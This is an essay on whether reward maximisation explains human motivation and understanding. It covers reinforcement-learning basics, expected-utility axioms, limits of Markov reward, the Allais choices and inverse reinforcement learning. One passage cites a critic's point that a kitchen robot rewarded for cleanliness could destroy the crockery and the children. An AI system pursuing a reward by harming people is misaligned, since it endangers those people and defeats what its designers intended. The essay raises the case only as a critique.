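# Reward Maximisation as an Account of Human Motivation and Understanding

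## What it means to say that people maximise reward

According to the reward maximisation account of behaviour, a person, an animal or a machine acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. Psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists work with some version of this account. The most exact version comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can obtain more reward by trial and error. Many researchers now use its mathematics to describe people, but they have not settled what "reward" refers to in a human being. UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, the announcement for a May 2026 meeting of philosophers and reinforcement learning researchers in Massachusetts, listed the interpretation of reward among the commitments that remain underexamined.

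The claim that people maximise reward can mean three different things. Applied to a parent who gets up at three in the morning because the baby is crying, it may mean that getting up ranks above the alternatives on some scale of outcomes, and that the parent's other choices rank above their alternatives on the same scale. It may mean that on earlier nights the crying stopped once the parent picked the baby up, and that the relief strengthened the habit. Or it may mean that the parent thinks of the relief and gets up in order to have it. Any one of these could be true of the parent without the others being true.

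### The basic terms

In the standard set-up, as Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a learner and an environment interact in steps. At each step the learner observes its situation and acts. One step later it receives a number, called the reward signal, and finds itself in a new situation. In an animal, the counterpart of the reward signal would be some event in the brain that drives changes in behaviour. The reward function determines how much reward each situation or action yields. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each situation. A parent who gets up on nine nights out of ten has a policy that gives getting up a probability of 0.9.

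What the learner tries to maximise is cumulative reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one.

Changing the discount factor γ can change which action maximises reward, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting up gives the parent a reward of −2 at the first step and then 1, for the peace, at each of the next three. Staying in bed gives −0.5 at all four steps, because the crying goes on. With γ = 0.9, getting up totals −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 0.44, and staying in bed totals about −1.72, so the parent gets up. With γ = 0, getting up totals −2 and staying in bed totals −0.5,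 so the parent stays in bed.

Value is the total future reward that a learner can expect from a situation or an action, given its policy. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses coffee to illustrate how value differs from reward. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which may be rewarding. Similarly, getting out of a warm bed has negative reward but positive value (at γ = 0.9). It would have a low value for a parent whose policy was to turn back at the nursery door, because that parent would leave the warm bed and get none of the peace.

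A reward signal measures how good the learner's action was but carries no information about what would have been better. Barto treats this as a main difference between reinforcement learning and learning from a teacher who supplies the right answer. A parent who walks a crying baby up and down, hums, and offers a bottle can't tell from the baby's quiet alone which action worked. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. To find out, the parent has to vary the actions on other nights, and some of those nights will go worse than they needed to.

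### How reward changes a prediction

A learner does not start out knowing the values of things. It has to estimate them, and one simple rule for doing so recurs throughout the literature on reward:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) rises by α × error

V(now) is the learner's estimate of the value of the present situation, V(next) is its estimate for the situation that follows, and α (alpha) is a step size that sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The error, called the reward prediction error, is the reward the learner received plus the value it now expects, minus the value it had predicted.

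Suppose an animal hears a sound and then gets food. The food is worth r = 1, the step size is α = 0.5, and no further reward follows the food, so V(next) is 0. The sound starts with a value of 0.

| Pairing of sound and food | Sound's value before | Error | Sound's value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each pairing closes half of the remaining gap, so the value approaches 1 and the error approaches 0. Once the animal fully predicts the meal, it learns nothing more from it. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx uses nearly the same case in slides from the Massachusetts meeting (*Evidentialism about Reward*, 2026), where a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese. But he adds the whole error at once, which amounts to setting α = 1, so the mouse learns the full value of the sound in a single trial and would lose all of it the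 first time the cheese failed to appear.

If the food fails to come on the fourth occasion, the error is 0 − 0.875, and the sound's value drops to about 0.44. The value drops less for an animal that learns more slowly. The animal also receives no reward during most of its day, but zero reward lowers the estimate on this trial because the animal had predicted more.

The term γV(next) allows learning at moments without reward. Suppose that after the third pairing a light comes on before the sound, with γ = 0.9. No food arrives between light and sound, so r = 0, but the sound now has a value of 0.875. The error at the light is 0.9 × 0.875, about 0.79, and the light's value rises from 0 to about 0.39. Haas borrows a comparison with weather forecasts. If Monday's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60 per cent, one can lower Monday's figure without waiting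 for Saturday.

So far the rule changes only predictions. To change behaviour, a learner must also use the result to update its policy. In one common design, which Barto describes, one component estimates value and another holds the policy. An action that turns out better than estimated becomes more likely the next time the situation arises. If the baby settles sooner than the parent predicted, the parent becomes more likely to pick the baby up next time. Neuroscientists became interested in the rule largely because the firing of dopamine cells resembles its error term.

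### Reward, pleasure, utility, fitness and goals

Although a reward in ordinary speech is something nice, people can receive reward in the sense used here without feeling pleasure. The two often occur together, but sugar and fat in the gut send reward signals to structures below the brain's cortex without the eater feeling anything. *Pleasure and Desire* classes this as unconscious pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's write-up of a 2023 discussion between Haas and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for the sake of a later achievement. This example is weaker than the gut signals because the athlete may still be seeking pleasure, only later. Haas and Sutton disagreed about how exactly reward relates to pleasure and pain.

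Utility, in the economist's sense, is a numerical summary of preferences. Suppose the parent prefers getting up to waking their partner, and waking their partner to staying in bed. One can score these options 10, 6 and 0, or 35, 23 and 5. The second set is the first multiplied by 3 with 5 added, and both describe the same preferences, including preferences between gambles on the three outcomes. Neither set is more correct than the other. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, extend the argument to reward functions. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until somebody connects it to preferences between ways of behaving.

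That seems right for a reward function that a modeller writes down to state a goal. But a reward signal in a brain happens at a particular time and has a size, and an experimenter could in principle block it. Haas similarly distinguishes economists who treat people as if they maximised an internal quantity from neuroeconomists who hold that the brain actually assigns values to the options.

Evolutionary fitness is reproductive success, which plays out over generations, so nobody receives it at a particular moment. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the usual evolutionary picture, in which the ultimate goal operates across generations, while the goals that serve it, such as keeping warm or finding food, operate within a lifetime. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that selection for fitness may explain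 the brain a baby starts with, and that learning from intrinsic reward, meaning reward generated inside the learner, may explain how that brain develops. But intrinsic reward doesn't always track fitness. An adoptive parent who gets up for a crying baby may feel the same relief as a biological parent when the crying stops, even though the baby carries none of their genes.

According to Abel and Ho, goals direct behaviour towards whatever would achieve them, and they combine with one another and with new knowledge. A parent who wants to settle the baby and also wants the baby's sister to stay asleep needs a plan that achieves both. If loud singing is best for the first goal and silence is best for the second, averaging them gives half-loud singing, which may achieve neither. And if the parent learns that the baby is teething, they can try to settle the baby by fetching a cold ring from the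 fridge. Unlike the parent's goal, a reward of +1 contains no information about babies or teeth. Reinforcement learning researchers use reward functions to represent goals, which is often convenient, but it is a choice about how to model them.

### Three claims about people and reward

An optimisation description is a claim that someone behaves as if maximising some quantity, whatever process produces the behaviour. Shaping by reward is a causal claim that reward signals changed the parent over the months, and that the parent would now act differently if the signals had been different. Aiming at reward is a claim that the parent represents reward itself as the goal and chooses actions in order to get it.

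Silver and colleagues grant that, in principle, any behaviour maximises some reward chosen to induce it. If getting up earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the parent who gets up is a perfect maximiser. The same description would fit a parent who got up by reflex and had never learned anything from reward. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, Stephen José Hanson suggested a furnace as a possible reward maximiser. Sutton replied that such a device drives an error to zero and has its instructions built in, whereas a reward maximiser has to work out what to do. An engineer can still describe the furnace as maximising the negative of the gap between the room's temperature and the setting, even though it never learned anything from a reward signal.

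Reward can shape people's behaviour without their aiming at it. The learning rule contains a reward, two predictions, a discount factor and a step size, and a learner can follow it without having any concept of reward. Months of relief may have made the parent quick to get up, even if the parent cares only about the baby. If the parent were offered a pill that brought the relief but left the baby crying, someone who aimed at relief would have a reason to take it, but most parents would presumably be appalled. A defender of the aiming claim can answer that the parent expects to feel guilty and is avoiding that. That may be true, but it is a further claim about the parent's mind, and the history of relief can't settle it, because that history would be the same either way.

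In standard reinforcement learning, the number the learner learns from is also the number it tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that these two roles are separate in people. On his account, reward signals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value, and the mind tries to obtain basic value. He compares this to sight, where a signal from the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the signal. One can accept that the two roles are distinct without accepting that basic value exists.

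The reverse inferences also fail, because a person or system can aim at reward, or be shaped by it, without maximising it. A gambler can aim at the thrill of winning but manage his evenings so badly that he gets less of it than a weekly card game would have given him. A learner shaped by reward may stop well short of any maximum. Barto remarks that in practice it usually matters more that a system keeps improving than that it ever behaves optimally.

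Evidence for one of these claims may therefore be no evidence for another. An economist's finding that a person's choices are consistent supports describing those choices as optimisation. To show that reward shapes behaviour, an experimenter has to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Showing that someone aims at reward requires a case like the pill, where the person has to choose between the reward and the thing that normally brings it.

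### From Bentham to "Reward is enough"

The oldest of these ideas is about people's aims. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by declaring that pain and pleasure govern everything people do. He meant both that pleasure is what people seek and that it is the standard of right and wrong.

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, shifted attention from what an animal seeks to how past outcomes have changed it. He shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a latch or a loop, and timed their escapes over repeated trials. His 1911 law of effect states that a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there, and that discomfort weakens the connection. Under this law, the cat does not need to foresee the outcome of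 its response for the connection to change.

B. F. Skinner, whose *The Behavior of Organisms* came out in 1938, left out satisfaction as well. An event reinforces a response, in the sense Barto traces to animal experiments, if it is suitably related to the response and makes the animal more likely to repeat it in the same situation. This account of shaping by reward involves neither feelings nor aims. It was difficult to apply to language, where critics found it hard to say what the reward was. Hanson recalls the stock example of a child who says "we go to the store", hears the correction "we went", and cheerfully says "go" again.

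Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, later set out to specify exactly which requirements on goals make this true, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among reinforcement learning's implicit assumptions. The hypothesis is about how goals can be described, so someone could accept it and still deny that people acquire their goals from reward, or that they want reward.

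In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, all at the AI company DeepMind, went further in "Reward is enough". They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of ...", meaning that they all help an agent collect reward from its surroundings. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals, because theirs is about the abilities that arise in pursuing any one such goal.

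Silver and colleagues' leading example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence would then all help it maximise that one reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that anything that does well in a rich enough environment needs such abilities. They separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would acquire them in practice.

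"Reward is enough" states that it "does not delve into the nature of the agent". When Hanson suggested that it should have discussed how an agent builds models of its world, Sutton answered that it could not, since it was about the problem and not about methods of solving it. So the main hypothesis offers no mechanistic account, meaning a description of the parts and operations that cause the behaviour. It also does little to identify which reward a person or animal is maximising. According to the paper, a squirrel maximising survival time, or minimising pain, would probably need much the same abilities as one maximising satiation. If so, a squirrel's skill with nuts is poor evidence that it maximises satiation, and a parent's skill with babies is no better evidence of what the parent maximises.

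Sutton was still willing to apply the idea to people. "Maybe we are just reward maximisers", he told Hanson, very complicated ones in a very complicated world, and he saw nothing demeaning in that.

### Motivation and understanding

If Sutton is right, reward should explain at least two things about the parent. The first is motivation, which includes why the parent gets up at all, why they do so at three in the morning when they would rather sleep, and why they might do it for this baby but not for the one next door. The second is understanding, a grasp of how or why things depend on one another. People show understanding by correctly answering questions about changed or imagined cases.

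Even if reward maximisation explained motivation, it would not necessarily explain understanding. Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information internal to the agent, including the numbers it uses to predict reward. By that definition, the animal with a value of 0.875 for the sound has knowledge. But it may not understand why food follows the sound, or whether food would still come if someone else worked the feeder. To predict that, it would need something like a world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from events and actions. In the AIhub interview, Sutton says that reward is enough to drive the creation of such a model, because an agent needs one to get the reward.

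Whether it always needs one is less clear. Two parents might both find that an extra layer of clothing stops their baby crying. One has learned only that the extra layer works, while the other understands that the baby cries when it is cold. Through the winter they do the same things and get the same relief. When the baby cries on a hot night in June, only the first parent reaches for the extra layer.

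## When behaviour can be described as maximising something

A claim that behaviour maximises something can be false, because some patterns of choice do not maximise any quantity of the kind meant. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns fit such a description when choices involve chance.

### Four axioms and what follows from them

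Suppose a customer in a bakery prefers an éclair to a bun and a bun to a plain roll. The baker also offers gambles, such as a coin flip between the éclair and the roll. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are conditions on her preferences among all these options.

Completeness means that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view is different from being indifferent, because indifference is a judgement about the options. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as things that people may be unable to compare.

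Transitivity means that if she prefers the éclair to the bun and the bun to the roll, she also prefers the éclair to the roll.

Independence concerns gambles that share an outcome. If she prefers the éclair to the bun, she must also prefer a gamble that gives her the éclair on heads and a roll on tails to one that gives her the bun on heads and a roll on tails, however the coin is weighted. She gets the same roll on tails in both gambles, so that outcome gives her no reason to change her preference.

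Continuity means that the coin can be weighted so that she is indifferent between a gamble on the éclair or the roll and getting the bun for certain. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, to get a better pastry would violate it. But people do accept such risks, for example when they cross a busy road to reach a better bakery.

If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Conversely, anyone who chooses by expected utility meets the four conditions. The baker can find her numbers by setting the éclair at 1 and the roll at 0, then adjusting the coin's odds until she is indifferent between the gamble and the bun. If that happens at a 60 per cent chance of the éclair, the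 bun has a utility of 0.6.

The baker can now predict choices the customer has never faced. A gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the éclair and a 70 per cent chance of the bun has an expected utility of (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0.6), or 0.72. A gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the éclair and a 30 per cent chance of the roll has an expected utility of 0.70. She should narrowly prefer the first gamble, and if she doesn't, her preferences break one of the axioms or the baker has measured them badly.

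### From utility to reward

Utility belongs to outcomes, whereas reward arrives step by step. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by treating a whole history, meaning everything an agent has observed and done so far, as the outcome. If the agent's preferences among histories, and among gambles on them, meet the four axioms, then every history has a utility. One can define the reward for a new experience t, coming after a history h, as the change in utility that it brings:

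r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. If the empty history has a utility of 0, these changes add up over a lifetime to the utility of the whole history. A goal that satisfies the four axioms can therefore be described as maximising cumulative reward.

However, this reward can depend on everything that came before. Suppose a man wants exactly one slice of cake a day, so a day with one slice has a utility of 1 and a day with none or two has a utility of 0. The reward for a slice from the bakery is then +1 if he has had no cake that day and −1 if a colleague gave him a slice that morning. For goals that span years, the reward may depend on years of detail, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning researchers normally assume a simpler reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only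 on the latest experience.

A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also meet a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same experience t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 inclusive and depends only on t. For example, if an evening at the opera has a utility of 10 and an evening of television has a utility of 4, the difference is 6. If a wait in the rain with a factor of 0.9 comes before each, the difference falls to 5.4.

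One can express "strength" through gambles alone, without assuming the numbers that the axioms should deliver. With a factor of 1, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin flips. One gives the wait followed by the opera on heads, and television without the wait on tails. The other gives the wait followed by television on heads, and the opera without the wait on tails. The agent has the same chance of waiting either way and doesn't mind which evening the wait delays.

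Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

A man who wants only one slice of cake breaks the fifth axiom. If he has had no cake, he prefers buying a slice to leaving the shop. Eating a colleague's slice first reverses that preference, which would take a factor of −1, and the axiom does not allow this. A Markov reward can represent his preferences if each moment of his experience includes whether he has already had cake. The axiom therefore restricts what information the reward can use as well as what the man can want.

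Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that dislikes variability. Suppose chance awards it 0 or 1 point with equal probability, and it then chooses to take another 0 or 1. If it always takes 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it takes the opposite of what chance awarded, its total is always 1. With a penalty of 4 points per unit of variance, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the best action depends on the earlier award. They attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom, but such a heavy penalty also violates independence, because the agent prefers 2 points for certain to 1, yet prefers 1 for certain to a coin flip between 2 and 1. The man's goal about cake is a clearer example because it meets the other four axioms.

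*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. One such task has two situations and two actions, and requires a different action in each situation. For example, a woman who alternates between home and the office might have to drink tea in one place and coffee in the other, with either arrangement acceptable.

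Suppose tea at home earns 5, coffee at home earns 3, and tea at the office earns 4. For the two acceptable routines to earn the same, coffee at the office has to earn 2. But then tea in both places earns 9, while each acceptable routine earns only 7. No other numbers would make both acceptable routines earn more than both unacceptable ones, because each pair of routines uses every combination of drink and place once, so the two pairs always have the same total.

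Such cases are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets at a time, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that their proof supplies counterexamples but does not fully determine which tasks have a Markov reward. But Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that, for a given task and environment, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The claim that behaviour maximises a Markov reward can thus turn out to be false, though this is much less likely for a claim that lets the reward depend on the whole history.

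### The Allais choices

Human choices also depart from the original four axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices, usually presented with these amounts:

| Choice | Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | – | 100% | – |
| First | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | C | – | 11% | 89% |
| Second | D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of x. Choosing A over B means that 1 is greater than 0.10x + 0.89, so x must be below 1.1. Choosing D over C means that 0.10x is greater than 0.11, so x must be above 1.1. No value of x satisfies both, so no utility function over money fits this pattern, however risk-averse the chooser is.

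The pattern breaks independence. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, while C and D share an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Without the shared part, both pairs present the same choice, between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. People apparently treat the shared part as relevant. Whether that is a mistake is disputed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which answers were rational. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side.

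An economist can still describe these choices as maximising by counting regret as part of the outcome. Someone who chooses B and gets nothing has given up a certain million and may feel terrible about it, whereas someone who chooses D and gets nothing would probably have got nothing anyway. Suppose "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome with a utility of −2, and $5 million has a utility of 1.2. A then has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02, or 0.99, while C has 0.11 and D has 0.12. The common choices, A and D, therefore maximise expected utility.

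That may be the right account of the people who choose A and D, since people do try to avoid regret. But the theory then rules out less. A person can answer the two choices in four ways, and utility over money rules out two of them, A with D and B with C. If the economist can add any amount of regret, the theory rules out only B with C. If the economist also assumes that some people enjoy having taken a risk, even when it fails, then losing on B can have a positive utility, and the theory fits all four patterns.

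The other way to protect the description is to treat the pattern as an error. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by separating people's goals from the behaviour they use to pursue them. Someone who chooses A and D may have goals that meet all the axioms but be bad at choosing between gambles. That is possible too, but then an observer can no longer infer a person's goals from their choices without knowing how well the person chooses.

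### What behaviour leaves open

A man walks past a bakery every morning without going in. His behaviour alone doesn't show whether he dislikes cake, loves cake but always chooses badly, or walks past from habit without weighing anything up.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell considered the easier version, in which the observer can assume that the behaviour is optimal. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a constant reward, which "explains any policy", as the computer scientist Mario Martin notes in a lecture on the subject, because every action earns the same reward.

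Watching an agent in different circumstances can narrow down which rewards would explain its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the same agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Their result applies to agents who choose with a particular kind of randomness, and the observer has to know what kind it is. For the man outside the bakery, the observer would already need to know how his wants lead to his actions.

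Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They treat a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, there is some planner that connects them. They construct three pairs that are especially simple, and these correspond to the three accounts of the man:

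| Account | Reward for walking past | Reward for going in | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He dislikes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| He loves cake but always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| He walks by habit | 0 | 0 | Walks past whatever the rewards are |

More observation would not separate these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains even then. Asking him doesn't solve it either if his answer is just more behaviour to interpret. To take "I can't stand cake" as evidence, the observer has to assume that he isn't also bad at describing his tastes.

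Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that scientists can't rule out the second account, absurd as it seems, by preferring the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each pair. All three pairs need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as any pair could be. A realistic account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to specify every bias and its size. For instance, it would have to include how far irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shift what they will pay for goods, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine.

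The argument from complexity is weaker than the rest. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are complex but do not prove it. Their point about reversed preferences does not rely on that argument. If one account fits a person's behaviour, so does an account that reverses all the rewards and has a planner that pursues the opposite of every reward, and the second is hardly any longer than the first. Simplicity therefore does not count against an account in which a man wants to starve, freeze and walk into traffic but fails every day, although it does count against one in which he chooses well everywhere except at the bakery, since the exception makes the account longer.

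Nobody believes in such a man, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. That seems right, and it applies equally to scientists. A researcher who infers a person's reward from their choices has assumed something about how well the person chooses, often that they choose perfectly apart from some random error.

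### The charge of emptiness

The claim that people maximise may be uninformative if a describer can always add regret or attribute a choice to error. In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, the economist Hodgson (2012) separates two claims that researchers tend to conflate. One of them, payoff maximisation, means choosing whatever has the highest expected explicit reward, usually money. This claim is testable, and experiments have refuted it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses and leaves both with nothing. A payoff maximiser would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Players in cross-cultural studies rarely reach this outcome.

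Hodgson argues that utility maximisation cannot be tested against evidence, because nobody observes utility and the describer can always add to it. Suppose a diner prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. These preferences seem to violate transitivity, but the third choice came later than the second, so the describer can say that the diner was choosing between slightly different versions of Z. This answer is always available because no two occasions are exactly alike.

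Hodgson's argument does not apply to every claim about utility, because there is a testable claim between the two he considers. He gives the case of a choice between $10 for certain and a 2 per cent chance of $1,000. Many people take the $10, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. That refutes payoff maximisation, but a utility function over money can easily account for the choice. If utility is the square root of the amount, the $10 has a utility of about 3.2 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.6. No utility function over money can fit the Allais pattern, so the claim that people maximise expected utility over money is testable, and it fails. The claim becomes untestable when the describer may redefine the outcomes after seeing the choice.

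Hodgson accepts that science needs some untestable principles. His deeper objection is that utility does not identify a cause. For example, saying that a chicken crossed the road to maximise its utility gives no information about the chicken or the road that would explain why it crossed.

Roitblat makes a similar criticism of "Reward is enough" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. He argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then use reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He compares this to the candidate doctor in Molière who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also recalls Noam Chomsky's objection to Skinner. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or might just as easily say "crooked" or suggest lunch. Skinner could explain any of these remarks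 afterwards, but only by assuming a suitable history of reward, which doesn't help predict what someone will say next.

Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, since most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Counting a "calling" or "personal fulfillment" as part of the reward could make it positive, but then one has to explain why only a few people have the calling, and it becomes unclear what entrepreneurs maximise or how they would know they were maximising it. He makes a similar argument about criminals, who could often earn more over a lifetime by other means.

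These cases are uneven as arguments against Silver and colleagues. Low lifetime income counts against the claim that criminals maximise income, a version of payoff maximisation, but Silver and colleagues never say that reward is money. Glukhov also objects that a would-be entrepreneur could not calculate the expected reward beforehand, or start enough companies to learn it. That is a good objection to a claim about how entrepreneurs decide, but not to describing their behaviour as optimisation.

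Glukhov's objection to the kitchen robot, another of Silver and colleagues' examples, is stronger. They suggest that a robot rewarded for cleanliness would need perception, memory, language and enough social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also keep the kitchen clean for ever by destroying the crockery and the children. Designers can rule this out by adding constraints to the reward. But if they keep adding constraints until the robot behaves well, they are choosing the reward to match the behaviour, and the reward can no longer explain that behaviour. Glukhov sees the same overreach in two older programmes, the economists' wealth-maximising *Homo economicus* and Skinner's behaviourism. He thinks both worked in a limited area before their supporters extended them to everything.

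Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They grant that some reward fits any behaviour, but call their own hypothesis "much stronger" because the abilities have to arise without anyone having written them into the reward. Their most extreme example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do well, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. The agent is rewarded only for collecting pebbles, so if those other abilities appeared, nobody could say that the person describing its behaviour had written them into the reward.

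This answers the accusation of circularity, at least in principle, because the reward is specified before the behaviour occurs and is far simpler than the behaviour. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is a real example. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game, and in Go it found opening sequences that were new to human players. The TechTalks essay objects that AlphaZero's designers also gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, and a method of searching through moves. That limits what reward alone explains, but the reward is still clearly defined.

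The reply is less convincing for people. Nobody has written down the human counterpart of the pebble rule, and researchers don't agree on whether there is one such reward or several. Silver and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to a "good" agent in a sufficiently rich environment. If an agent maximised its reward for years and never developed language, a defender could say that the agent wasn't good enough or the environment wasn't rich enough. Someone would have to set those standards before the agent started for the hypothesis to be testable.

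### What gives the description content

Describing behaviour as optimisation becomes informative when the describer fixes the reward before seeing the behaviour, uses fewer adjustable numbers than there are observations, and then predicts new cases correctly. Even a reward proposed after the event can be refuted if it is specific enough. Roitblat repeats an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised the theory that Aztec human sacrifice was a response to a shortage of meat. If the purpose had been to get meat, the Aztecs should have used the bodies efficiently and fed the hungry. But only privileged people, who already had enough food, ate any of it, and they ate only certain parts. This evidence would not have counted against a theory that the Aztecs were maximising "whatever they valued".

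Regret can pass the same kind of test if the economist holds it fixed. Suppose someone who chose A and D is offered a choice between $1 million for certain and 10 chances in 11 of $5 million. An economist who had seen only the choice of D and fitted a utility function over money to it would put x above 1.1 and predict that the person takes the gamble. But if losing this gamble brings the same regret as losing B, the choice of A over B implies that the person takes the certain million. With the earlier figures, the gamble scores (10 × 1.2 − 2) / 11, or about 0.91, against 1 for the certain million. If the person gambles, the assumption of fixed regret was wrong. The economist can still say that regret varies with the odds, but that adds another adjustable number, which needs its own test.

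The number of records a reward description can fit can depend heavily on how many adjustable parts it has. Suppose the bakery tries ten different prices, and an observer records whether the man buys cake at each price, once when he has had breakfast and once when he hasn't. That makes 20 mornings and 1,048,576 possible records. If the observer gives each morning its own reward, all of these records fit. Suppose instead that cake is worth one fixed sum to him after breakfast and another before it, and that he buys whenever the price is below that sum. Each condition then has 11 possible patterns, from never buying to always buying, so only 121 records fit.

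If his record is among the 121, and he also behaves as expected at an eleventh price, the observer has learned something about him that could easily have been false. The observer can reasonably say that he behaves as if cake were worth, say, £3 to him on an empty stomach. But he also behaves as if he hated cake, loved parting with money, and reliably picked whichever he liked less, because that account gives the same prediction at every price. To rule it out, the observer needs either an assumption about how people choose or evidence of what goes on inside him when he chooses.

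## How an optimisation description differs from a mechanism

A man who buys cake whenever it costs less than £3 may imagine the taste, think of what else the money would buy, and compare the two. He may instead buy from habit and notice the price only when it is shockingly high, or he may never spend more than the loose change in his pocket, usually about £3. In each case he behaves as if cake were worth £3 to him. But if the bakery starts taking cards, the man who relied on his loose change may begin to pay more, while the others have no reason to.

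The neuroscientist David Marr set out a standard way of separating such claims in his book *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and Boza reproduces his questions for each in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. At the computational level, one asks what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate. At the level of representation and algorithm, one asks how the system represents its input and output, and what steps it uses to turn one into the other. At the level of implementation, one asks which physical parts carry out those steps.

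Marr's example was a cash register, which computes sums. Addition is appropriate because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and the order of the goods should not change the bill. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives the algorithm as adding the last digits first and carrying if they come to more than 9. The implementation is wires and transistors.

The claim that people maximise reward belongs to the computational level. A mechanistic account has to describe the algorithm, the implementation, or both.

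### The billiard player and the warbler

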